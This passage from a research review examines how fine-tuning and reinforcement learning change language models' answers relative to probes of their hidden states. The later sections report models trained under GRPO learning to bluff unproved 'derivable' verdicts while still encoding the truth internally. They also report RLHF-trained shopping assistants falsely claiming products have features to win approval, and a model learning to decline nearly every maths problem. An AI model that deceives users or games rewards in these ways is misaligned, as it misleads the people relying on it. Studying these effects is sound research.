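The stated share of AI texts also affected post-trained models more than base models. Raising it from 20% to 80% should shift an ideal judge's log odds by ln 16, or 2.77. The base models shifted by 0.18 to 1.40, and five of the six post-trained models by 3.67 to 10.93. Part of this difference arises because the post-trained models' log odds were more extreme in general. Accuracy at a fixed threshold would mix such shifts with changes in how well the model tells the texts apart, which is a good reason to compare stages by d′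 or AUROC.

A third result came from fake hotel reviews, where the gap between probes and answers stayed wide in every model after post-training. Probes distinguished fake reviews from genuine ones with a d′ of 2.5 to 3.0, but no model's answers exceeded a d′ of 0.86 before or after post-training. Some models' answers improved slightly and others got worse.

### Locating the change by combining two models

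A model may not use the information a probe finds, so Laubrock also intervened in the model's computation. One method, model stitching, joins the lower layers of one version of the model to the upper layers of the other. It needs no adapter here because both versions come from the same pretrained weights.

Stitching the two versions of Apertus after layer 8 means running the prompt through the first 8 layers of the base model, then passing every token's hidden state to the last 24 layers of the SFT model, which produce the answer. Repeating this at different layers, and with the two versions swapped, shows which layers' weights are enough to produce the difference between the two versions.

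In models that combined base and SFT layers, the lower layers decided the result, which suggests that SFT changed more than the final step of turning a judgment into a word. On the textbook summaries, the Apertus hybrid with 8 base layers at the bottom had a d′ of 0.59, at least as good as the base model's 0.43. With 8 SFT layers at the bottom and 24 base layers above, d′ was −0.50. In OLMo 2, the first 6 SFT layers were enough to produce the full decline.

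For negated statements, the improvement came from the middle layers. In OLMo 2, the SFT model still judged about as well when its bottom 8 layers were replaced with the base model's, but it did no better than the base model when 16 were replaced. In Apertus, the improvement disappeared gradually as the number of replaced layers rose from 8 to 16. This agrees with *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (Harada, Yamauchi et al., 2025), which found, across more than 1,000 SFT models trained for the study, that weight changes in the middle layers correlated most strongly with better performance.

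However, stitched models can behave unlike either parent. The −0.50 in Apertus is well below the SFT model's −0.04. On a control task far from chance, nearly all the stitched models stayed within or close to their parents' range, but Laubrock did not run a control near chance, where small disturbances can easily reorder the items.

Activation patching is more selective, because it replaces hidden states only at chosen tokens. The researcher runs the SFT model on a prompt and saves its hidden states after some layer. The researcher then runs the base model on the same prompt, overwrites its states at the chosen tokens with the saved ones at that layer, and lets the base model finish the computation. If the base model's d′ moves halfway to the SFT model's, the patch has transferred 50% of the difference.

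For authorship, patching the SFT model's states into the base model at the text's own tokens had no effect at layer 16. The Apertus base model stayed at 0.43, but fell to −0.42 when the states were patched at the question after the text. From layer 14 onwards, the tokens after the text carried the difference between the base and SFT models in both Apertus and OLMo 2. In the lower layers, the text's tokens carried part of that difference in Apertus and none in OLMo 2.

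For negated statements, the difference also appeared at the tokens after the statement from about the middle layer onwards. In earlier layers, the statement's own tokens contributed in all four models that Laubrock traced. The table gives the largest share of the improvement that these tokens alone transferred to the base model.

| Model | Largest share from the statement's tokens | Layer |
|---|---|---|
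| OLMo 2 7B | 82% | 12 of 32 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 45% | 12 of 48 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 23% | 14 of 32 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 19% | 11 of 34 |

In OLMo 2, replacing the base model's states for the statement's tokens with the SFT model's raised d′ from 0.34 to 2.59, even though the layers above and the other tokens' states still came from the base model. The base model could evidently use a better representation of the statement when given one. The result was similar when the statement came before the question, so the change doesn't depend on knowing the task in advance. SFT changed how OLMo 2 encodes a negated statement, which contradicts a strict reading of the superficial alignment hypothesis. In Apertus, most of the improvement came from the tokens after the statement, which fits the hypothesis better.

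Patching shows where two models differ at a given layer, but not which computation produced the difference, because earlier layers have already passed information from a statement to the tokens after it.

### Whether a base model's probes still work after post-training

For the authorship texts, Laubrock also trained probes on one version of each model and tested them on the other. At the text's tokens, this lowered d′ by at most 0.15 on average at any depth. Most of those probes had the maximum d′ on the newspaper segments and textbook summaries, so small changes would not show there, but on the chats the largest loss was only 0.16. At the last token, the average loss was between 0.7 and 1.9 in the upper third of the network.

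Some of this loss arises because the signal moved to a different direction, and refitting the probe can recover that part. But the refit probes at the last token also became less accurate in four of the six families on at least one set of texts. In the upper third of the network, the losses on the newspaper segments and the textbook summaries were 0.52 and 0.90 in Gemma 3 4B, 0.57 and 0.47 in Gemma 3 12B, and 0.41 and 0.70 in OLMo 3 Think. In Qwen3, the loss on the textbook summaries was 0.38. Apertus gained on one set and lost on another, and OLMo 2 showed no decline.

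The gap can widen even when the signal weakens. On the textbook summaries, Gemma 3 12B's answer score fell by 0.95 and its probe score by about half as much.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* that truth probes still work well after post-training, even at the last token. They compared the base, SFT and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B. They subtracted the average hidden state of false statements from that of true ones and used the resulting direction as a probe. They trained it on five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth, rotating through all six.

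The base model's probe averaged 91.3% accuracy on the SFT model and 93.2% on the Instruct model across the six sets, compared with 90.6% and 92.7% for probes trained on those models. It was less accurate on the base model itself (89.5%), which suggests that post-training left the truth direction in place and made the signal along it slightly clearer. Adding the base model's direction to the hidden states of the post-trained models also flipped their true-or-false answers as effectively as adding their own.

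These results are compatible with Laubrock's. Du and colleagues put four worked examples in every prompt and trained on several kinds of statement at once. Both choices probably favour a general direction that lasts through training. They did not compare the probes with the models' answers on these sets, so the results show that the signal persisted but not whether the gap changed.

Patching experiments by Du and colleagues also point to some change. The hidden states that most affected a true-or-false answer were at nearly the same tokens and layers before and after post-training. Inserting base-model states into a post-trained model almost always worked, but inserting post-trained states into the base model often failed. The researchers conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of facts usable and adds new ones.

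The direction for refusing harmful requests changed much more. Llama Instruct refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own "refusal direction" from the hidden states cut this to 1%, while removing the base model's direction left it at 95%. Whether a base model's direction stays useful therefore depends on the property it represents.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) studied probes for whether a model should refuse a request. In four model families, probes trained on the base model kept similar accuracy on the instruction-tuned version. The angle between the probe directions before and after tuning was a poor predictor of how well the probes transferred.

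After post-training, a truth probe may still work on some statements, such as those about cities, but fail on answers meant to please a user. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested whether probes for plain truth also detect sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, and found that they did so substantially better in base models than in chat models.

### How training labels set the direction of the readout

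SFT improved judgments of negated statements but worsened judgments of authorship, possibly because the training data covered the first task and not the second. Laubrock searched the 939,344 conversations in OLMo 2's SFT data and found 2,685 requests to judge statements true or false, but none to judge whether a text was AI-written. A text search can miss requests with unusual wording, and the correlation doesn't prove that the true-or-false examples caused the improvement.

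Laubrock therefore fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without 1,994 judgments of whether German news texts were AI-written. The labels for these judgments were correct, random or based on the stereotype that AI-written texts are more formal. The table gives the d′ of the answers.

| Test texts | No added judgments | Random labels | Stereotype | Correct labels | Official SFT |
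|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New texts like the training news | −0.30 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 4.28 | −0.14 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | −0.06 | −0.35 | 2.18 | −0.54 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 1.39 | −0.50 |
| Short chats | 0.04 | −0.21 | −0.29 | −0.58 | 0.38 |

Correct labels greatly improved the answers on news and textbook texts, although a different AI model had written the AI versions of those texts. The same labels made the answers on the chats worse than chance. Adding an unrelated yes–no task in the same format had neither effect, so practice with the format doesn't explain these changes.

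The probes changed much less than the answers did. At the last token, the probes' d′ on the chats fell from 1.42 in the base model to 1.32 after training with correct labels. The gap on the chats grew from about 1.5 to 1.9, entirely because the answers got worse.

Training on the news labels had apparently taught the model to rely on features that distinguish AI news from human news but indicate the opposite in chats. Laubrock tested this by training a probe on the original base model's representations of news texts and applying it to the chats, where it ranked AI and human messages in the wrong order. Its scores for individual messages correlated at 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, but only at 0.04 with those of the models trained on random labels. Classifiers based on words or letter sequences correlated less strongly with the answers (0.32 and 0.43). The fine-tuned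 models seem to have used a signal that the base model already represented.

Fine-tuning on about 2,000 examples can therefore improve or reverse a model's judgment while leaving the internal signal almost as readable as before. The experiment doesn't explain the decline after the official SFT, which training on the ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce. Those conversations made up only about 2% of the official data, and Laubrock trained small add-on matrices instead of all the weights.

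### When the probe and the answers improve together

On another test, both scores improved greatly during the official OLMo 2 post-training. Ravulapalli and Chadha gave each saved version of the 7B model their test of names paired with tasks. The prompt contains the information needed for the answer, so the test measures how well a model uses that information, not how well it recalls stored facts.

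Wrong answers fell from 194 per 400 trials in the base model to 58 after SFT, then to 49 after DPO and 48 after RLVR. The probe's accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953 at SFT and then levelled off. If both scores cover the same trials, SFT reduced the rate of wrong answers by 34 percentage points and raised the probe's accuracy by 16.6 points.

| | Base | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 0.787 | 0.953 |
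| Answer accuracy | 0.515 | 0.855 |
| Raw gap | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Log-odds gap | 1.25 | 1.24 |
| Wrong answers per probe error | 2.3 | 3.1 |

The raw gap shrank by almost two-thirds, but the log-odds gap stayed the same. SFT made the correct pairing easier to read from the hidden states and made the model more likely to give it, while the relation between the two barely changed. Because the probe improved too, the result can't be explained by the model making better use of an unchanged internal signal. SFT may have strengthened the representation of the pairings, or the fine-tuned model may have carried the answer more clearly to the last token. Ravulapalli and Chadha say their comparison cannot establish at which stage the underlying representation formed. They have not released all the code and data behind these figures, so others cannot yet fully check them.

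In the code version of Olmo 3's RL-Zero branch, which skips SFT, accuracy with ten pairings in the prompt fell from 0.590 to 0.510 over 2,400 training steps. Probe scores also fell, from 0.864 to 0.714 for a frozen probe from the base model and from 0.864 to 0.792 for refit probes. The refit probes lost about as much as the answers did, so the gap between them would hardly have changed. However, another analysis in the same paper showed no clear trend in the refit probe, so the loss of internal signal is less certain than the loss of accuracy. The reward depended only on code, so it did not directly encourage the model to keep its skill at matching names to tasks.

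## What reinforcement learning with checkable rewards changes

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, RLVR trains a model on its own answers, so its effect depends on what the model already says and which answers get the highest reward. In one study, it made models state facts they had rarely produced before. In another, it taught models to give a verdict that conflicts with what their hidden states encode.

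### How GRPO strengthens an answer

Both studies use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model samples a group of answers to one prompt, for example eight, and a checker scores each one. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. Standard GRPO also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

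If all eight answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect on the model. GRPO therefore cannot directly reinforce an answer the model never samples. It can still change that answer's probability indirectly, because training on one prompt changes weights the model uses for every other prompt.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, work out how strongly a group pushes the model when there are two possible answers. If the model gives the first answer with probability h, and the two answers earn μ₁ and μ₂ on average, the expected push towards the first answer in a group of n samples is

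(n − 1) × h(1 − h) × (μ₁ − μ₂)

Suppose the model has a 1% chance of giving the right answer to an obscure question, and a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. In about 12 of 13 groups, all eight samples are wrong, so the group doesn't change the model. When exactly one sample is right, the group's average reward is 0.125, so the right answer gets an advantage of 0.875 and each wrong answer gets −0.125. The table shows how the training signal changes as the right answer becomes more likely.

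| Probability of the right answer | Groups with both right and wrong answers | Expected push |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.007 |
| 1% | 8% | 0.07 |
| 10% | 57% | 0.63 |
| 50% | 99% | 1.75 |
| 99% | 8% | 0.07 |

Training raises the probability of a right answer nine times as strongly when that probability is 10% as when it is 1%, so a right answer that starts out unlikely gains slowly at first and then quickly. If the most common wrong answer starts at 60%, greedy decoding gives it every time until the right answer becomes more likely, and then gives the right answer every time. But the model could already produce the right answer before this training, since even at 1% it has a 92% chance of appearing at least once in 256 samples.

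### Better recall of facts absent from training

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, tested whether GRPO improves the recall of stored facts. They trained instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B on short factual questions, which the models had to answer without consulting documents or writing any reasoning first. The reward was 1 if a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, judged the answer correct, and 0 otherwise. To rule out memorization, Yang and colleagues removed every test question about a fact that also appeared in the training questions.

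They compared GRPO with three other training methods on the same data. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the three models. "Own correct answers" means that the model repeatedly sampled answers and trained on the correct ones.

| Training | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 24.8 | 20.5 | 4.4 |
| SFT | 57.3 | 26.2 | 25.8 | 4.4 |
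| DPO | 57.5 | 25.5 | 21.2 | 4.4 |
| Own correct answers | 59.5 | 29.7 | 24.9 | 4.4 |
| GRPO | 65.2 | 39.1 | 27.1 | 4.3 |

On the first three benchmarks, GRPO raised accuracy by about 10 points on average, compared with 4 for training on the model's own correct answers and 3 for SFT. Yang and colleagues credit the combination of learning from the model's own current answers and making wrong answers less likely as well as right ones more likely. GRPO's advantage was largest on Natural Questions, while SFT did nearly as well on PopQA.

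Spending more computation on each question did not replace the training. Taking the most common of 32 sampled answers hardly helped, because this method fails whenever a wrong answer is more common than the right one. Written reasoning helped more. How much it helped varied between models and benchmarks, but it always helped less than GRPO.

The improvement also carried over from one benchmark to another, except where SimpleQA was involved, so the models had learned more than the answer style of a single benchmark. Some of the improvement might still come from guessing. The reward for "I don't know" is zero, the same as for a wrong answer, so training favors attempting an answer even when the model would previously have declined.

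Larger models gained about as much as smaller ones. On Natural Questions, GRPO raised the 7B Qwen2.5 from 21.4% to 34.1% and the 72B version from 34.6% to 49.6%. The 7B model after GRPO almost matched the 72B model before it. In log odds, the gain was between 0.62 and 0.76 at all four sizes from 7B to 72B, so there is no sign that larger models had less left to recover.

### Where the new correct answers came from

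Yang and colleagues argue that GRPO made the models more likely to give answers they already produced occasionally, rather than teaching them new facts. To test this, they counted how often the right answer had appeared in 128 samples for each test question that a model got wrong before training. On Natural Questions, the trained model answered about 52% of these questions correctly when the right answer had appeared 9 to 16 times, and about 84% when it had appeared at least 65 times.

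The trained models got 6–13% of the questions right even when the right answer had not appeared once in 128 samples. An answer with a probability of 1% is absent from that many samples 28% of the time, so some of these answers were probably rare rather than learned during training.

A second test gave the models more attempts. The trained models found the right answer in one or two samples about as often as the untrained models did in 16 or 32. With 256 samples, the difference nearly disappeared, as it would in the worked example. This supports the idea that the untrained models already encoded the right answers, but a model could also guess correctly by chance in 256 attempts, especially when the answer is a year or a country. Yang and colleagues did not use a probe, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the facts also became easier to read from the hidden states. If they stayed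 equally easy to read, GRPO narrowed the gap by improving the answers.

The hardest training questions were the most useful. Yang and colleagues split the training questions by the same count of right answers in 128 samples and trained on subsets of equal size. Questions with no right samples produced 83% of the gain from the full training set, those with 3 to 64 produced 70%, and those with 65 or more produced 31%. These figures come from separate training runs, so they do not add up to 100%. On the hardest questions, the average reward began near zero and rose steadily, because the model occasionally sampled a right answer and GRPO reinforced it. Easy questions soon stop contributing because nearly all the answers in a group are right.

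On SimpleQA, the models started at 3.6–5.4% and changed by less than one point in either direction. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the models producing too few right answers to reward. A second result supports their explanation. When they rewarded only answers that matched the reference word for word, the gains on Natural Questions shrank from 13–16 points to 1–4. But models of this size may also not have stored most of SimpleQA's facts, which would leave little to recover.

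### A reward that can favour bluffing

In Yang and colleagues' experiment, a right answer always received a higher reward than a wrong one. Bottman and Oblomkov studied rewards for which this isn't guaranteed. Their motivating example is a model that judges whether a program is correct. Tests can prove that a program has a bug, but not that it has none. If the reward is based on tests, the model will therefore be rewarded for calling a faulty program correct whenever the tests miss the bug.

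Most of Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments use logic problems whose correct answers are always known. Each problem gives some facts, some rules and a goal. The model must answer either "derivable", with a proof that the goal follows, or "underivable", with a list of everything that does follow. To imitate the programming case, they rewarded unproved claims of "derivable".

| Problem | Answer | Pay |
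|---|---|---|
| Derivable | "Derivable" with a valid proof | 1 |
| Derivable | "Derivable" without a valid proof | b |
| Underivable | "Derivable" (a bluff) | b |
| Underivable | "Underivable" with a valid list | r |
| Either | "Underivable" without a valid list | 0 |

On an underivable problem, a bluff always earns b. An honest attempt earns r if the list is valid, which happens with probability p, so it earns pr on average. If k of the n answers in a group are bluffs, the group's average is expected to be

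(k × b + (n − k) × pr) ÷ n

Subtracting this average from what each kind of answer earns gives the expected advantages:

bluff: ((n − k) ÷ n) × (b − pr)

honest attempt: (k ÷ n) × (pr − b)

The two always have opposite signs. In any group with both kinds of answer, GRPO favours honest attempts when pr is greater than b. Honesty should therefore survive when

pr ÷ b > 1

The starting model for problems with two-step proofs wrote valid lists 77% of the time (p = 0.77), so r must be more than 1 ÷ 0.77, or about 1.30, times b. Bottman and Oblomkov set b at 0.6, so r must be above about 0.78.

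In a group with two bluffs and six honest attempts, if r is 0.621, an honest attempt earns 0.48 on average and the group's average is 0.51. Bluffs then have an advantage of +0.09 and honest attempts average −0.03, although a successful honest attempt earns slightly more than a bluff. If r is 0.831, an honest attempt earns 0.64 on average, and the advantages become −0.03 for bluffs and +0.01 for honest attempts.

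Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule in seven settings, including two in which models judged Python programs and one in which a model could decline mathematics problems. No run with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse, which they define as at most 20% honest verdicts. Some runs with pr/b slightly below 1 also avoided collapse. The models were small (1.5B to 3.8B parameters), and many results near the threshold are based on one run each. The rule also assumes that GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that with the division, the threshold for this starting model would fall to about r = b, but they did not test this.

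In the mathematics setting, a right answer earned a reward of 1, a wrong answer received a penalty, and "I don't know" always earned 0. The model was right 70% of the time, so answering had a higher average reward than declining as long as the penalty was below 0.70 ÷ 0.30, or about 2.3. With a penalty four times as large, the model learned to decline at least 99% of the test problems, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

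### Why honesty can dip or recover during training

The simple rule considers only underivable problems, but the model trains on derivable ones too. There, "derivable" is the right verdict, and reinforcing it also makes the model more likely to say "derivable" elsewhere. Bottman and Oblomkov add a correction term, κ, for this spillover:

p̃r ÷ b > 1 + κ, where κ = s × (W₂ × c) ÷ (W₁ × b)

Here p̃ is the success rate of honest attempts, weighted towards problems on which the model still gives both verdicts. W₁ and W₂ are the sums of h(1 − h) over the underivable and derivable problems, so problems on which the model always gives the same verdict contribute nothing. The term c is how much more reward the model gets for answering "derivable" than "underivable" on derivable problems. The coupling s compares how strongly training on derivable problems changes the verdict on underivable ones with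 how strongly training on underivable problems changes it.

For the two-step starting model, s was 1.03, W₂ was 1.57 times W₁, c was about 1 and b was 0.6. This makes κ about 2.7, so p̃r/b would have to exceed 3.7 for honesty to rise from the first step. But the model soon outputs "derivable" on nearly every derivable problem, so W₂ shrinks and κ falls. Within 11 to 18 steps, training was favouring honesty in all five runs that Bottman and Oblomkov followed. In the four runs with pr/b at 1.07 or 1.25, honest verdicts fell from 99% to 84–94%, then recovered to 94–98%.

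The spillover also works in the other direction. With pr/b at 3, the two programming models became good at finding bugs, but they called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct, down from 80% and 74% before training. Raising the reward for honestly reporting bugs eventually makes a model report them in correct programs too.

The success rate p also rises, because only valid lists earn r and training makes the model better at writing them. Bottman and Oblomkov isolated this effect with a "lottery" reward, which gave r at random for 77% of honest attempts, whether or not the list was valid. The two rewards are worth the same at the start, but writing better lists doesn't increase the lottery reward. The table gives the share of honest verdicts at the end of each run, after 160 steps for the 0.95 row and 100 for the others.

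| pr/b at the start | With the checker | With the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0% |
| 0.93 | 76%, 35% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 85%, 68%, 78%, 83% | 0%, 1%, 0%, 0% |
| 1.07 | 94%, 96% | 87% |
| 3.00 | 100% | 100% |

At 0.95, the checked runs became much less honest before they recovered, and honesty in one fell to 6%. Meanwhile, their success rate rose from 0.77 to 0.86 or 0.87, which raised the current value of pr/b to about 1.06. At 0.80, honest attempts disappeared before they had improved enough. Bottman and Oblomkov describe this as a race between honest attempts improving and bluffs displacing them.

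### What a probe finds after honesty collapses

A model that calls everything derivable might have lost the ability to tell the two kinds of problem apart. To find out, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a linear probe on the starting model's hidden states at the last token of the prompt. The probe identified derivable problems with 99% accuracy. They then applied this frozen probe to the trained models and also fitted a new probe to each one. The table shows six of the runs on two-step problems.

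| Run | Honest verdicts | Refit probe, accuracy | Frozen probe, accuracy | Frozen probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker, pr/b = 0.40 | 0% | 97.5% | 50.8% | 0.916 |
| Checker, pr/b = 0.80 | 0% | 97.5% | 64.2% | 0.976 |
| Lottery, pr/b = 0.95 | 1% | 97.9% | 72.5% | 0.987 |
| Checker, pr/b = 0.95 | 85% | 98.3% | 95.0% | 0.999 |
| Checker, pr/b = 1.07 | 94% | 98.8% | 95.8% | 1.000 |
| Checker, pr/b = 3.00 | 100% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 1.000 |

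In all ten collapsed runs from this starting model, the frozen probe still ranked the problems well, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99. The refit probes were at least 97.5% accurate, while the models answered "derivable" every time and were right on only half the problems. Training had widened the accuracy gap between probe and answers from almost nothing to nearly 50 points.

The frozen probe's accuracy fell because its scores for underivable problems had risen. They were still lower than the scores for derivable problems, but 55–98% of them had passed the cutoff set before training, so the probe labelled those problems derivable, much as the models' own answers did. The results on three-step problems were similar but less clear, because the original probe was only about 90% accurate. In the six collapsed runs on these problems, refit probes were 88–90% accurate and the frozen probe had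 an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95.

The frozen result is itself useful evidence, since reinforcement learning can rotate the direction in which a model encodes a distinction. But the starting model's verdicts were almost always true, so the probe may have learned to predict both the truth and the coming verdict. The shift in its scores suggests that it tracks both to some extent. Surface clues probably don't explain the remaining signal, because Bottman and Oblomkov made each underivable problem by changing one term in one rule of a derivable problem.

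The comparison also uses the model's verdict, so it doesn't show how much information about the correct answer remains in the output probabilities. The small Qwen3 model that answered YES to all 1,200 of Villuri and colleagues' logic problems still ranked them well by its output scores. Something similar may have happened here. A coupling near 1 means that early updates shift the verdict on all problems by about the same amount, and a uniform shift would make every answer "derivable" without changing how the model ranks the problems. In that case, much of the new gap would come from a badly placed threshold.

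### Answers that improve through written reasoning

Both experiments measured answers that the model gives without reasoning first. Most RLVR trains models to reason at length before answering, which can improve an answer even if the model encodes that answer no better when it processes the question.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as State Transition*, compared seven versions of Qwen2.5 7B on 16 test sets of logic puzzles, syllogisms, mathematics and factual questions. The versions were two pretrained models, two instruction-tuned ones, two trained to imitate the written reasoning of DeepSeek R1, and one trained with GRPO alone. A probe read the answer from the hidden state of the prompt's last token, before the model generated any text. The model then generated reasoning of any length before giving its own answer. For four of the true-or-false sets, the table gives the largest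 improvement of any other version over the base model, in percentage points.

| Test | Probe before generation | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles, hard | 2.1 | 30.1 |
| Syllogisms, hard | 3.6 | 20.0 |
| Mathematics | 10.8 | 49.1 |
| Factual questions | 2.4 | 10.8 |

On every test set, the largest gain in probe accuracy was less than a quarter of the largest gain in answer accuracy. The models had therefore become much better at working out answers, while the hidden state formed on reading the question encoded only slightly more information. On four of the syllogism sets, the probe could not improve because it was already 100% accurate in the base model, but the pattern also holds on the other twelve.

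These figures do not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The two maxima in a row can come from different models, and the models that imitated DeepSeek R1 did better than the GRPO model on both measures. Zhang and colleagues also trained a few special input tokens along with the probe, which gave it some ability to learn the task itself. In a network with random weights, the probe reached 35–57% on the multiple-choice syllogisms, where always picking the most common answer would score 25%.

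When Zhang and colleagues applied probes partway through the written reasoning, the probes' accuracy rose steadily on the harder puzzles and the mathematics but stayed flat on the factual questions. The text itself caused most of the rise. Reasoning written by DeepSeek R1 raised the probe's accuracy even in the base model, while meaningless dots of the same length did not raise it in the instruction-tuned model. On mathematics problems, the probe's confidence in the right answer before generation barely predicted whether the R1-trained model would answer correctly (AUROC 0.57), but its confidence after the reasoning predicted this well (0.90).

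The size of the gap depends on when the probe is applied. Before generation, the probe did better than the models' answers on 10 of the 16 test sets, but strong reasoning models did better than the probe on the harder sets. After the reasoning, the probe usually did better than the answers again. If the gap closes when the probe is applied before generation, that may only mean that the model has learned to solve the problem in its written reasoning.

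Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tracked one intermediate quantity, the carries in addition problems with two to six digits, across saved stages of the 7B Olmo 3 Instruct. Averaged over layers, probes at the last token of the prompt identified the carry into a column correctly 71.1% of the time after SFT and 73.8% in the final model, compared with 57.3% for always guessing the more common value. For the carry out of a column, the figures were 72.2% and 72.7%, compared with 54.8% for guessing.

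Accuracy without written reasoning hardly changed either. On the 290 problems that both models completed in both formats, it was 86.6% after SFT and 86.9% in the final model. With written reasoning, it was 89.0% and 93.1%. Reasoning therefore raised accuracy by 3.8 points more in the final model, but this difference could be due to chance (95% interval −2.1 to 9.7).

The reasoning itself did seem to improve. When Dalton replaced the SFT model's complete reasoning with the final model's, the SFT model's accuracy on 100 problems rose from 89% to 96%, and the final model's rose from 91% to 95%. But both models could answer 98–99% of these fairly easy problems correctly without any reasoning, so the final model's reasoning mainly helped by misleading them less often.

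The carry probes are a weak test of what RLVR changes. They were trained on only 125 problems for the final model and 192 for the SFT model, because the final model often failed to finish its reasoning on long sums. The final model had also gone through DPO before RLVR, so either stage could have caused a change. Shifting the hidden states along the probe's direction had no clear effect on the answers, so it is uncertain whether the models use the signal the probes found.

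### What decides whether the gap narrows or widens

The formula for GRPO's push explains both the recovered facts and the bluffing. The push is towards the truth when the true answer gets more reward on average than the false one, and away from it when the true answer gets less. In factual recall the true answer always got more, so training moved probability towards the truth. On the logic problems the true verdict got more only if the model could back it up often enough, and below that threshold training moved probability away from the truth. The size of the push depends on h(1 − h), which is close to zero when the model almost never gives the true answer, as on SimpleQA.

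The formula doesn't describe the internal signal. When researchers measured that signal in models trained with checkable rewards, it changed far less than the answers did, so whether the gap grew or shrank depended on the answers. This may not hold when the reward is unrelated to the skill being tested. In the Olmo 3 branch trained on code, the answers and the probe both got worse.

The same reward can have opposite effects on two models because the success rate depends on the model. Bottman and Oblomkov used r = 1.39b on problems with three-step proofs. The starting model wrote valid lists 66% of the time, so pr/b was 0.92, and its three runs ended with 20–47% honest verdicts. Another version of the model had first been trained with a reward given only for valid proofs and lists. It succeeded 77% of the time, so pr/b was 1.07, and its three runs ended with 78–82% honest verdicts.

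## What training on human approval changes

In preference training, the reward depends on which answers a judge prefers, and a judge who can't check an answer may prefer a false one to a true one. Training then makes the false answer more likely, just as RLVR did when a bluff earned more reward than an honest attempt. Most studies of this problem use no probe. They compare a model's claims with its own output probabilities, so they measure a gap between two outputs, and the hidden states might encode information that doesn't appear in either.

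### How approval can reward a false claim

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained models as shopping assistants. A simulated customer wants a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The assistant has a table of three options and their features, while the customer sees at most the prices. After the conversation, the customer buys one option or none, and a judge compares the service with that of another assistant.

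A judge who rates the conversation as soon as it ends can only go by how well they expect the purchase to turn out, and the assistant's claims shape that expectation. If the assistant falsely says "yes, it has 8K", the judge approves, and the disappointment comes too late to affect the reward.

The study scores a purchase as 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product lacks the feature. If the product has it, the score is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. When Llama 2 7B was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while the average purchase score fell below zero, so customers would on average have done better to buy nothing. When the judge saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before rating, both measures rose. Both versions used reinforcement learning, so the difference was due to the timing of the approval. The judge was a larger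 language model, Llama 3.1 70B, so the experiment can't show how often human raters would make the same mistake.

### An index of indifference to truth

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) then asked whether these models still believed the truth when they made false claims. The title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced with indifference to truth, unlike a lie, which is meant to contradict it.

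The study collects two numbers for each statement. The belief, p, is the probability of "yes" when the researchers ask the model whether a product has the feature. The claim, y, is 1 if the assistant told the customer that it does and 0 if it did not. Another language model reads the reply to decide this. The bullshit index is

index = 1 − |r|, where r = ((μ₁ − μ₀) ÷ σ) × √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the average beliefs for statements with y = 1 and y = 0, σ is the standard deviation of all beliefs, q is the share of statements with y = 1, and r is the ordinary correlation between belief and claim. An index near 0 means that claims closely follow or closely reverse beliefs, and an index near 1 means that the two are almost unrelated.

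Suppose a model's beliefs about four products are 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, so their standard deviation, σ, is 0.316. The table shows the index for three invented sets of claims.

| Products claimed to have the feature | μ₁ | μ₀ | r | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

In the second row, the model still makes the claim only for the products for which the claim is most likely to be true, but it now needs less confidence to do so. The index rises anyway, so it doesn't distinguish a lower threshold for making a claim from claims that ignore the model's belief.

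### What happened to the claims

To test the claims, the researchers used the cheapest of the three products, the one that would please the customer most if it had the feature. They set its entry for that feature in the assistant's table to present, absent or not specified, turning 1,200 scenarios into 3,600. The results table shows the share of Llama 3 8B's replies that claimed the feature was present.

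| Entry in the assistant's table | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Llama 2 7B changed similarly, from 22.3% to 79.1% when the table did not specify the feature and from 18.8% to 70.9% when the feature was absent. In one example, a customer asked for a microwave with a quick-start button. The table didn't specify whether the cheapest microwave had one. Before RLHF, the assistant pointed this out. Afterwards, it claimed that all three microwaves had the button.

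The bullshit index, which the researchers calculated on the original 1,200 scenarios, rose by 0.285 (95% interval 0.216 to 0.355).

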